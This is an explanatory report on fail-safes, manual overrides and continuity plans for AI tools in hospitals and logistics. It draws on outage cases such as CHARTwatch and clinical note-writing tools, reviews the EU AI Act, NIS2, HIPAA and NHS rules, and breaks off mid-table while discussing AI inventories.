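# Fail-safes, manual overrides and continuity testing for AI in hospitals and logistics

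## What fail-safes, manual overrides and continuity plans do

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag patients who are getting worse, suggest doses, sort scans by urgency, write notes and plan staffing. Logistics companies use it to forecast demand, route vehicles and run warehouses. Any of these systems can stop, go wrong or need to be switched off, and the work usually cannot wait for repairs.

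A fail-safe puts a system into its least harmful state when the system fails. A manual override gives a person the authority and practical means to reject, correct, pause or stop what an AI system does. A business continuity plan sets out how an organisation will keep its essential services running during a disruption. Engineers and emergency planners used all three long before AI. Few studies have tested them on AI, so much of the evidence comes from outages of electronic record systems, medical devices and automated transport.

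### An alert tool stops in mid-shift

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, an AI early-warning tool on a 78-bed general medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Every hour a script collects each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs, and a model estimates the risk that the patient will die or need intensive care. If the risk is high, the tool sends an alert to the phones of the ward doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Twice a day the charge nurse also gets an email with every patient's risk group, and uses it to match the sickest patients with the most experienced nurses. The tool was online for more than 99% of its first year, so it could have been offline for up to 87 hours.

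This outage is invented, but the tool's settings are real. At 14:20 a database update cuts the tool's connection to the hospital's records. The 15:00 run cannot fetch new data, and the script emails the project team. The tool keeps producing scores because it accepts data up to three hours old, but by 18:00 the last good data are too old and the scores stop. The project team sends the ward a prewritten downtime notice. The charge nurse has to staff the night shift without risk groups, so she goes round with the bedside nurses and puts the patients who worry them on four-hourly observations. At 22:00 the connection is back. The team compares fresh scores with the patients' charts, finds nothing unusual, and sends a second notice that the tool is working again.

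This one evening illustrates most of the basic terms. Downtime is any period, planned or not, when a system is unavailable, and here it lasted from 18:00 to 22:00. The three-hour limit is a fail-safe because it prevents the tool from scoring patients on stale data. The safe state is the condition a system should enter when it fails, which here is to show no scores and notify the ward. A fallback is a simpler system or manual procedure that takes over the AI's task, in this case the nurses' round. Manual override was available throughout, because a doctor could disregard any alert and the project team could turn the alerts off.

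The notice to the ward matters because nurses cannot tell from a quiet phone whether their patients are stable or the tool has stopped working. CHARTwatch sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day, and on 56 days, nearly one in ten, it sent none. If alerts came at random at that average rate, about 27% of 12-hour shifts would pass without one.

### Unavailable, wrong or switched off

An AI system can be unavailable, it can run but produce wrong outputs, or people can decide to switch it off. Each of these situations calls for a different response.

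Unavailability is the easiest failure to recognise. For about an hour and a half on the morning of 27 April 2026, clinicians who opened Accurx Scribe, a British AI tool that writes up consultations, got a sign-in error. According to the company's own account (Accurx, 2026), its supplier Tandem Health had made a change that increased the memory each request needed, and the Monday rush then exhausted a database. Clinicians went back to writing notes by hand. Because they saw an error, they did not think the tool was recording when it wasn't, though some learned of the outage only when they tried to start a consultation. The response to such an outage is to tell people, start the fallback and restore the system.

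In a silent failure, the system keeps running but produces wrong outputs. Staff don't start the fallback because they don't know they need it. Once they discover the fault, they have to stop the system and also trace the patients or orders that the bad outputs have already affected. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that people found the fault only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. The figure is rough because Bajaj worked alone on a small set of incidents that was not specific to health care, treated one class of failure as silent by definition, and included the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not AI.

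Staff may decide to switch off an AI system even when it isn't broken. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI tool that looks for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Across those 24 hospitals, Fierce Healthcare reported, daily alerts rose 43% in the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case while the number of inpatients fell 35%, or about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. The researchers thought the model might have lost accuracy as the mix of patients changed. They also said, in remarks quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, which could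 explain why a larger share of them set off alerts. So the model may have been right and still produced more alerts than the nurses could use. When staff switch off an AI system deliberately, they can choose the moment and prepare the fallback first, provided that someone on duty has the authority to do it.

### From detection to return

The safeguards work in sequence. First, a monitor or a failed script reveals the problem, or a nurse notices it. Control then passes from the AI, automatically through a fail-safe or by hand through an override. The fallback takes over the work, and the AI returns only after checks. A gap at any step makes the others ineffective. For example, even an excellent paper procedure is no use if nobody notices that it is needed.

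The safe state for an automated system depends on its task. A conveyor belt can usually just stop. Stopping is much less suitable for a closed-loop device, which measures a patient and adjusts treatment by itself. If the automation in an insulin pump fails, for example, the patient still needs insulin, so a fixed, preset rate is usually safer than stopping delivery.

Staff can also restrict an AI system without shutting it down completely. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of private US healthcare organisations, describes four steps for responding to AI incidents. Staff first limit how often the system can run, then restrict its inputs and outputs, then remove some of its functions, and finally shut it down. The Council wants a clinical continuity plan for each step, because people have to do the work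 that a partly working system no longer does.

The fallback has to work despite whatever brought down the AI. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables both the main system and its backup. In the Toronto example, the nurses could fall back on bedside observations because they could still measure and chart them. If the same database fault had disabled the electronic charts, they would have needed paper charts as well.

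Returning an AI system to normal use can also involve rollback and revalidation. Rollback means going back to an earlier version of a model that is known to work. Revalidation means checking again, on local data, that a restored or changed model performs as required. A server that responds again is evidence that the system is running, but not that its outputs are right.

### Continuity and recovery plans

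An organisation writes these steps down in a business continuity plan, which covers how to keep the service going, and a disaster recovery plan, which covers how to restore the technology and data. During an outage, staff follow both plans at once, often with different people in charge of each. In a hospital, for example, ward managers look after patients by other means while engineers repair the system.

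The *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper for radiology and radiation therapy departments, divides a continuity plan into prevention, preparation, response and recovery. Prevention starts with studying the clinic's actual workflow, which may differ from the intended one. Preparation means designing and rehearsing alternative processes. The paper addresses cyberattacks, and nothing in the four-part plan is specific to AI.

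Four measures quantify the plans. The table illustrates them with two invented AI tools, one that moves urgent head scans to the front of a hospital's reading queue and one that forecasts orders for a food warehouse.

| Measure | Meaning | Head-scan tool | Warehouse forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business impact analysis | Study of which functions matter most and how fast their loss does harm | Doctors find brain bleeds later; harm begins within hours | Buyers reorder from last week's figures; shelves run short after two days |
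| Maximum tolerable downtime | How long a function can be lost before the harm is unacceptable | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Recovery time objective (RTO) | Target time for restoring the function | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Recovery point objective (RPO) | Most recent data, measured in time, that the organisation can afford to lose | 15 minutes of scan flags | 1 day of sales data |

The recovery time objective (RTO) has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, or the plan allows for unacceptable harm even when everything goes right. Guidance from AMC PSO, a US patient safety organisation, defines maximum tolerable downtime in one place as the time a process can stop without significant harm, and in another as the time a core system can be down before recovery work begins. The same number cannot be used for both, because a hospital that starts recovery only when it reaches the first limit will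 exceed it.

The impact analysis has to assess each function separately, because the effects of losing similar tools can differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites one hospital deployment in which AI cut the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage from 512 minutes to 19. It also cites a stroke tool that alerted the treatment team 22 minutes sooner than standard care. If an outage brought back the old way of working, detecting a typical haemorrhage would take about eight hours longer, while the stroke team would typically be alerted 22 minutes later, a delay that still matters a good deal in stroke care. Nobody measured an actual outage in either case.

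Recovery time and recovery point can also differ in practice, because a service may resume before the data from the outage is recovered. On 12 February 2026 Microsoft's DAX Copilot, which writes clinical notes from recorded conversations, stopped delivering summaries after a change at Azure OpenAI, the cloud service that runs the underlying models. Pingoru's *Nuance incident* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's status notices. In the first, at 13:30 UTC, Microsoft reported a rollback and normal processing. At 21:07 it was still investigating, and at 22:12 it announced that notes for new consultations were back to normal. Consultations from the outage had to be reprocessed, which was about 90% complete the next afternoon, and Microsoft closed the incident only on 17 February. A clinician could therefore have a working tool and still lack the notes for that morning's patients. The premature all-clear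 is a good reason for a hospital to run its own check before it sends staff back to a tool.

Organisations find out whether a plan works by rehearsing it. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their response to an invented incident. In a live switch-off test, the organisation turns the AI off at a planned time and uses the fallback for real work. AMC PSO recommends that IT and clinical staff test their security response and recovery plans together at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. Its advice grew out of record-system outages and ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment.

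### What AI adds to an ordinary outage

Plans of that kind assume that people will know when a system has failed, but with AI they often will not. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* contrasts obvious equipment failure with models that produce confident, incorrect outputs, which clinicians may then act on. One cause is drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when the data or setting changes after developers build a model. The paper's example is an embryo-scoring model built with data from patients aged 28 to 38, which may do worse for patients over 40. Changes unrelated to AI can also cause drift. While the Toronto team was testing CHARTwatch in the background, the hospital moved to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. The new test used a different scale, so the team had to rewrite its code to convert the values.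 If the laboratory had changed the test a year later, with the tool in live use and nobody checking, the model would have kept producing scores from unconverted values.

Outside suppliers can also cause failures. Both note-writing outages began with a change made outside the hospitals and clinics. The tools visibly stopped in those cases, but a supplier can also alter a model so that it keeps working but gives different answers. Bajaj lists silent updates by an upstream provider as a separate type of failure. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that AI products are updated more often than traditional software, and that an update may reset security settings to their defaults. It also describes record systems and medical devices that gained AI features through routine updates, with no AI risk assessment. Hospitals have no fallback for these features because they do not know the features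 exist. Rollback is also less dependable for AI than for ordinary software, where engineers can usually reinstall the previous version. An older AI model may carry the same corrupted training data, or may no longer suit a patient population that has changed since its release.

The hardest problem AI adds to continuity planning is that hospitals reorganise their work around the tool. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) draws on 40 interviews, held between 2019 and 2021, with 35 people who develop, use, manage or regulate healthcare AI in England. They worried about what Macrae calls failure cascades, in which a problem spreads quickly through a system of care with few chances to step in. Macrae first used the term when analysing the fatal Uber self-driving car collision in Arizona in 2018. In hospitals, interviewees feared that an important AI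 system might suddenly become unavailable because of a technical fault or because the company behind it had shut down. By then the clinic may have rebuilt its whole pathway around the tool. If scan results arrive within seconds, while the patient is still in the room, the clinic no longer has the appointments, staff or habits for results that take weeks. It also cannot quickly switch to another product, because each one is specialised and tied into its setting.

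The interviewees proposed what Macrae calls failure isolators, features that let people identify a failure and keep it from spreading to dependent parts of the system. In practice, this meant giving each AI tool a narrow, clearly specified job and auditing it routinely. They also wanted hospitals to keep the human skills and staff needed to take the work back. One developer warned against relying on the common practice of having the AI hand a case to a person when its confidence is low, because neural networks "can be highly confident *and* wrong".

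Stroke-triage software provides an example of an isolator. *U.S. FDA Warns Not to Use AI-Imaging Stroke Triage Software for Diagnosis* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration reminded hospitals in 2022 that these tools do not remove scans from the reading queue, and that a doctor should still interpret the scans they do not flag. If the tool fails or misses a clot, a doctor will still read the scan, though perhaps later than the patient needed. Macrae's interviewees contrasted this with "hard" triage, in which the AI removes apparently normal X-rays from the list and no clinician looks at them.

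These accounts describe what experienced people expect to go wrong, and Macrae did not set out to measure outages. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, a study of AI that reads breast-screening images on its own, has the same limitation. Its participants listed AI shutdowns, and a system reaching the end of its technical life, among the risks that could delay a diagnosis. The two note-writing outages of 2026 were actual events, but they affected a task clinicians still knew how to do by hand.

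## What laws, standards and guidance require

Few laws deal with the failure of AI systems, and those that do mostly put the duty on the maker. Most continuity duties for hospitals and logistics companies come from data security and emergency rules that do not mention AI. Those rules still matter because an AI tool is another system that can stop working.

The duties fall on makers, suppliers and user organisations. A maker develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. A supplier provides the maker with parts, such as cloud hosting or the underlying model. A user organisation is the hospital or warehouse company that uses the system. The duties also differ in how binding they are. Breaking a binding law can bring a penalty. A condition of payment or accreditation binds only organisations that seek either one, though few American hospitals could manage without Medicare, the federal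 insurance programme for older and disabled people. Voluntary guidance binds nobody unless a regulator adopts it or a contract includes it.

### What makers must build under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its main safety duties apply to systems classified as "high-risk". Under the Act, makers of AI systems are "providers" and organisations that use them are "deployers". A hospital that builds a high-risk tool for its own use can be both.

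Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an unofficial online copy, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system at all. They must also be able to intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

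Article 14 of the EU AI Act amounts to a loosely worded legal right to a manual override. Makers have to provide the abilities to override and stop the system only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Article sets no time within which a stop has to work. A maker may build the measures into the product or specify measures for the user organisation to carry out, so on a literal reading a written procedure for disconnecting the tool might be enough. The Article also treats a halt as the safe state, so makers of closed-loop devices have to look to device standards for more suitable rules. It doesn't require anyone to plan who will do the system's work after it stops.

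Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Makers must take technical and organisational measures to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Both the redundancy and the plans are optional, so a maker can comply without a backup if it achieves robustness in another way.

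The Article also sets no required level of accuracy or robustness. Makers declare their own accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and the European Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, concludes that the Act requires resilience against disruptions to performance. It also draws on machine-learning research to identify difficulties in applying the provisions, and is intended to help the people writing the missing standards and benchmarks.

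Article 25 places a narrower duty on suppliers. A company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the maker what information, technical access and help it will provide. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, restated this duty and introduced fines for breaching it. The regulation exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. The agreement is meant to let the maker comply with the Act. It does not have to guarantee any level of availability, or any warning before a change like the ones that stopped the two note-writing tools in 2026.

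### What user organisations must do under the EU AI Act

Article 26 requires user organisations to follow the maker's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A night nurse who can see that a tool's alerts are wrong, but has to wait until morning for a manager to turn them off, lacks that authority. The duty to follow instructions also gives buyers a reason to ask the maker to include a fallback in them, because staff would then have to use it.

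User organisations must also monitor the system, manage the data they feed into it and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The duty most relevant to continuity applies when using the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the organisation must then suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities without undue delay. A hospital that suspends a triage tool immediately needs another way to sort patients, but Article 26 does not require it to have one ready.

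User organisations must also report serious incidents. The Act defines these to include death, serious harm to health, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended law). If an AI fault closed a distribution network for three days and engineers then restored it, the company could argue that the disruption was reversible and therefore not reportable. It would still have to report the fault if a patient was seriously harmed because medicines did not arrive, since the definition covers indirect effects.

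Organisations that make or use AI already have a related duty, in force since February 2025, to address their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union softened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Articles 14, 15 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for some systems, but the technical standards and national authorities that makers needed were late. The amended Act has two start dates, which depend on how a system comes to count as high-risk:

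- 2 December 2027 for systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices

Annex III includes AI that sorts emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or triages emergency patients. It also includes AI that assigns work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, which could cover a warehouse system that gives workers tasks according to their past speed. Its critical infrastructure category lists safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in hospital wards or warehouses. A demand forecast or a delivery-routing tool is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, even if a company depends heavily on it.

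The July 2026 amendments also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that a company uses solely for efficiency, convenience, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever the maker sells it for. A study of what happens when a tool stops can therefore affect the tool's legal status, but only if the tool is in a regulated product or an area listed in Annex III.

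Medical devices remain under the Act. An AI device is high-risk if device law already requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A tool that only writes up consultations would usually not be high-risk, unless it qualifies as such a device. The Commission can now limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law gives equal or better protection, and must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts that deadline a year later, but the official text has 2027. These limits could reduce a maker's duties on oversight and fail-safes, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would take medical devices out of most of the Act.

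The European Union has already moved machinery, a category that includes many warehouse robots and automated conveyors, to a part of Annex I where only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements it must carry over include those on human oversight and robustness. They do not include Article 26, which sets out users' duties, so a warehouse company will not take on those duties just because its robots contain AI.

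The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. If a company first sells an AI heart monitor in Germany in June 2028, a private hospital could buy an identical monitor in 2030, and neither the maker's duties under Articles 14 and 15 nor the hospital's under Article 26 would apply to it. When makers update an AI product often, it is hard to predict which update will count as a significant change. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include state-run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

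### Continuity duties under NIS2

The NIS2 cybersecurity directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, is the EU law that comes closest to requiring a continuity plan. It covers most medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including healthcare providers, transport, postal and courier services, and food distribution. Article 21 requires them to manage risks to the network and information systems they use. Their measures must cover supply chain security and business continuity, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. They must also have procedures for assessing whether the measures are effective.

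NIS2's list of duties does not mention AI, but an AI tool that a hospital uses to deliver care is part of its information systems. NIS2 therefore covers the forecasting and routing tools that the AI Act leaves out. However, the duties are so general that a hospital could write a sound plan for restoring its servers without deciding how nurses would work if the AI failed while the servers kept running. The duties also depend on national laws, which many governments failed to pass by the deadline of 17 October 2024.

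Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets more detailed rules for some suppliers, including cloud companies, data centres and managed IT services. They must test their continuity and recovery plans at planned intervals and after significant incidents. The cloud company that hosts a hospital's AI may therefore have a more explicit duty to test its plan than the hospital has under the directive.

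### Binding rules and payment conditions in the United States

For about two decades, American hospitals have had to plan for the loss of their computer systems. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its contingency-plan section, 45 CFR 164.308(a)(7), requires a data backup plan, a disaster recovery plan and a plan for operating in emergency mode. It also lists two "addressable" measures, which are testing the plans and ranking applications by how critical they are. An organisation can leave out an addressable measure if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable and appropriate, and adopts an equivalent where that is reasonable.

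The rule protects patient data more than patient care. Its emergency mode requirement, for example, covers the processes that keep patient information secure during a disruption. A hospital could restore every record on time and still have no plan for finding deteriorating patients without its alert tool.

In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version. Organisations would have to rank their systems by criticality, test their contingency plans at least once a year, and have written procedures for restoring critical systems and data within 72 hours. The proposal would also remove most of the distinction between required and addressable measures. It has no legal force unless the department issues a final rule. The 72-hour limit would also be far too long for some AI functions. The hypothetical head-scan tool in the earlier table had a maximum tolerable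 downtime of two hours, so a hospital could meet the proposed limit while leaving the tool down for 36 times that long.

Hospitals must meet Medicare's emergency-preparedness rule, 42 CFR 482.15, to take part in Medicare and Medicaid, two US public health insurance programmes. The rule requires a hospital to have an emergency plan based on an assessment of all hazards and to test it twice a year. One test must be a full-scale exercise with the local community or, if that is not possible, a functional exercise within the hospital. The other can be a second full-scale exercise, a drill or a tabletop exercise. The hospital must then analyse its response and revise the plan as needed. If it has had to use the plan in a real emergency, it can skip the next full-scale exercise.

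The hospital chooses the scenarios for its two exercises, so it could rehearse a flood and a bus crash every year and never practise working without its AI. The rule also allows it to use one of the exercises to rehearse an AI outage, without adding a third.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical devices, not how hospitals run their wards. Its guidance on AI-enabled devices is not binding, but makers seeking the agency's authorisation have good reason to follow it. The guidance on predetermined change control plans explains how a maker can get approval in advance for updates to a model. The maker describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve, and it should not release an update that fails. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device, including how makers might monitor its performance after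 sale. These documents address whether the device works and leave the hospital to decide what to do when it doesn't. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software, leaving more such tools without active oversight. A hospital cannot assume that any regulator has examined how those tools fail.

Montana's SB 212, passed in 2025, requires an operator whose critical facility is wholly or partly under AI control to write a reasonable risk-management policy after it deploys the system, taking account of a recognised framework. The operator does not have to show that it can shut the AI down. The bill's short title refers to "shutdowns" of AI-controlled infrastructure, and an early version would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control, so summaries that rely on either one overstate the law.

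### Clinical safety standards in the English NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides responsibility between makers and users more evenly than the American rules do. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT, and DCB0160 to the NHS organisations that deploy it. Both have legal standing under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. In the versions issued in 2018, each party must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and keep a log of the hazards its system could create. It must then reduce the risks to an acceptable level and set out its reasoning in a safety case. The standards cover health IT in general, so they apply to an AI tool whether or not it is a medical device.

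Neither standard specifically requires a fallback for AI. But the loss of a system is an obvious hazard to log, and once a hospital names a paper procedure as its control for that hazard, it has to put the procedure in place and check that it works. The hospital does not have to plan for a hazard that nobody has logged, such as a tool that runs but gives wrong scores.

### Voluntary guidance

The most specific advice on fallbacks is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is voluntary. It comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and cybersecurity authorities in six other countries. Operational technology means computers that control physical processes, such as ventilation and power in a hospital or conveyors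 in a warehouse.

The agencies want operators to have a fail-safe that returns any process using AI to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance thresholds that trigger the fail-safe when the AI falls below them, and add steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their incident plans. They should also avoid letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved. The agencies think large language models, the technology behind chatbots, should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings.

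The document gives unusual attention to whether people could take over from the AI. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so the agencies advise training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. They also advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection, and to get contract terms that let the operator turn AI features off. If a hospital cannot turn off the AI in its ventilation controls, staff cannot override it, even if hospital policy says they can.

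The advice is less complete on testing. The agencies want operators to test an AI system on dedicated equipment, then in realistic conditions, and only then in live use, but the document has no comparable sequence for testing the fallback. Its worked example is an invented AI tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, and none of them measures how well the plant would cope without the tool. The principles rest on expert judgement, and the agencies do not report trials of the safeguards they recommend. They acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT systems.

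The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is broader and less detailed. It calls for organisations to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and to make people responsible for those mechanisms. It also calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers. It sets no deadlines or thresholds. The framework gains some legal weight when laws refer to it, and a Montana operator can use it as one of the frameworks for its policy.

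For hospitals, the fullest guidance is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's April 2026 guide, which includes the four steps described earlier for restricting a faulty system. It covers a purchased AI product from the decision to buy through supplier checks, contract, installation, monitoring and incident response to retirement. The first step is to decide whether the hospital needs AI for the task at all. The guide sorts products into four levels by the harm a failure could do. Response plans should include coordination with the supplier and procedures for rolling back a model, and hospitals should revalidate products after updates. Small and rural hospitals have a shorter set of baseline requirements.

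The guide is voluntary, and according to its disclaimer, following it does not guarantee compliance with any law. Its two leaders were Ed Gaudet of Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations, and Samantha Jacques of McLaren Health, a hospital group. The contributors included hospitals, insurers and device makers. The guide recommends detailed supplier assessments and continually updated inventories, which are the kind of work such software supports, though Censinet's involvement does not make the advice wrong. A small hospital might reasonably start with the fallback for its two or three most important tools. The guide does not cover AI that a hospital builds for itself, so a home-grown tool like CHARTwatch would need separate rules.

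The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, quality monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. Having a fallback is not one of them, and a hospital can keep its accreditation without adopting any of the seven.

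### Fallbacks, tests and pass marks

The table compares the texts on whether anyone has to have a fallback and whether anyone has to test it.

| Text | Who bears the duty | Force | Fallback | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required; people must be able to stop the system | No test of the stop function specified |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Makers | Same dates | Optional | Benchmarks still to come |
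| AI Act, Article 26 | User organisations | Same dates | Not required, even when they must suspend use | Monitoring of the AI only |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors | Binding through national law | Continuity measures required; AI not named | Must assess whether measures work |
| HIPAA security rule | US healthcare organisations and their data suppliers | Binding | Required for data and emergency operation | Addressable |
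| Medicare emergency rule | US hospitals | Condition of payment | Emergency plan required | Two exercises a year, on any hazard |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Makers | Voluntary | Not addressed for hospitals | Tests of model updates |
| Montana SB 212 | Operators of AI-controlled infrastructure | Binding | Not required | Not required |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Makers and NHS organisations | Binding in the English NHS | Required if the safety case relies on one | Must check that the chosen controls work |
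| CISA principles | Infrastructure operators | Voluntary | Recommended for every process using AI | Staged tests of the AI |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | Voluntary | Recommended for high-risk outside AI | Regular evaluation of the AI |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guide | US healthcare organisations | Voluntary | Recommended | Revalidation after updates |
| Joint Commission guidance | US healthcare organisations | Voluntary | Not among its seven elements | Quality monitoring of the AI |

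None of the binding texts expressly requires an organisation that uses AI to keep and rehearse a fallback for a particular AI function. The Medicare rule has the strongest testing requirement, but hospitals can meet it without including their AI in the tests. The NHS standards could lead to a tested fallback for a specific tool if the hospital identifies the hazard and chooses a fallback as the remedy. The operational-technology principles call for the right kind of fallback but are not binding.

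None of these texts sets a pass mark for a fallback, such as the longest acceptable delay in reviewing an urgent scan or the share of orders a warehouse must still ship. The proposed 72-hour limit under HIPAA would be the nearest equivalent, but it would measure how fast an organisation restores its systems, not how well staff manage without them. The FDA's change plans include pass marks for new versions of a model, but not for fallbacks.

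Tolerable downtime varies so much that a single legal limit would be too strict for some AI functions and dangerously lax for others. A law could still require each organisation to set its own limit for each important AI function and to show through regular tests that its fallback stays within that limit. Until a law does, a hospital or logistics company can comply with every binding rule in the table and still not know whether it could work without its AI.

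## Ranking AI functions by the harm their loss would cause

Each organisation has to decide which AI functions it could manage without, and for how long, because no law sets these limits. It needs a complete list of its AI functions, an estimate of how quickly losing each one would cause harm, and a map of what each one depends on.

### Listing every AI function

An AI inventory should list functions rather than products, because one product can do several jobs, some far more urgent than others. A hospital's record system might predict sepsis and missed appointments, and also draft replies to messages. A week without the appointment predictions would waste some clinic time, but a patient could die if the sepsis predictions were lost overnight. A warehouse system may likewise forecast demand, assign storage locations and plan picking routes.

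*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends a central, searchable inventory of clinical AI tools. Each entry gives the tool's purpose, its intended users, the conditions for using it and the person accountable for it. The paper also recommends that every tool have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, even if an outside company supplies the tool. For continuity planning, an entry also needs the fallback, the longest tolerable outage and the name of whoever can switch the tool off at night.

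Most hospitals get at least some of their AI as part of a larger system. According to ASTP/ONC, the US government's health IT office, 71% of American hospitals in 2024 used predictive AI connected to their record system. Of those hospitals, 80% got it from the company that makes the record system, 52% bought from other suppliers and 50% built their own. The 71% figure excludes hospitals that answered "don't know", which probably have the poorest inventories. It also excludes generative AI, which 31.5% of hospitals had in their record systems that year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review.

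Jason Adams, a data director at UC Davis Health, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling the rise of 'shadow AI'* that even the people who request a product often don't know it contains AI. Staff also bring in tools themselves. In a Wolters Kluwer survey reported by eMarketer, 17% of respondents admitted using unapproved AI tools, and about one in ten had used one for direct patient care.

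An inventory also goes out of date quickly. Eleven US federal agencies reported 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from GAO, the government's audit office. At that pace, a year-old list would miss nearly half of what is in use. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories from an earlier round, and two included items that were not AI. Hospitals may do no better. In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2025), only 29% of respondents had policies in force for keeping a model inventory and signing off models, and 48% were still drafting their AI policies.

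The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests several ways to find AI that is already in the building:

- Search network traffic and domain-name lookups for connections to known AI services.
- Look for programs that use unusual amounts of computing power.
- Search software lists for common AI packages.
- Compare the hospital's medical devices with the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices.
- Review any exceptions that managers have granted for particular AI uses.

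These methods can miss some AI tools. If a supplier's server forwards data to an AI model, the hospital will see only ordinary traffic to the supplier. The FDA list leaves out tools that are not medical devices, such as most note-takers. It would also help to sit with staff for a shift and ask where each score, suggestion or draft on their screens comes from. The Council's sample policy keeps any embedded AI switched off until a committee has reviewed it, which is the safest approach where the supplier allows it.

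### The four impact levels

Each of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's four impact levels keeps the safeguards of the levels below it and adds more.

| Level | What a failure could do | Examples | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Little or nothing; users easily spot errors | Word prediction, email completion, meeting scheduling | Downtime plan, human oversight plan |
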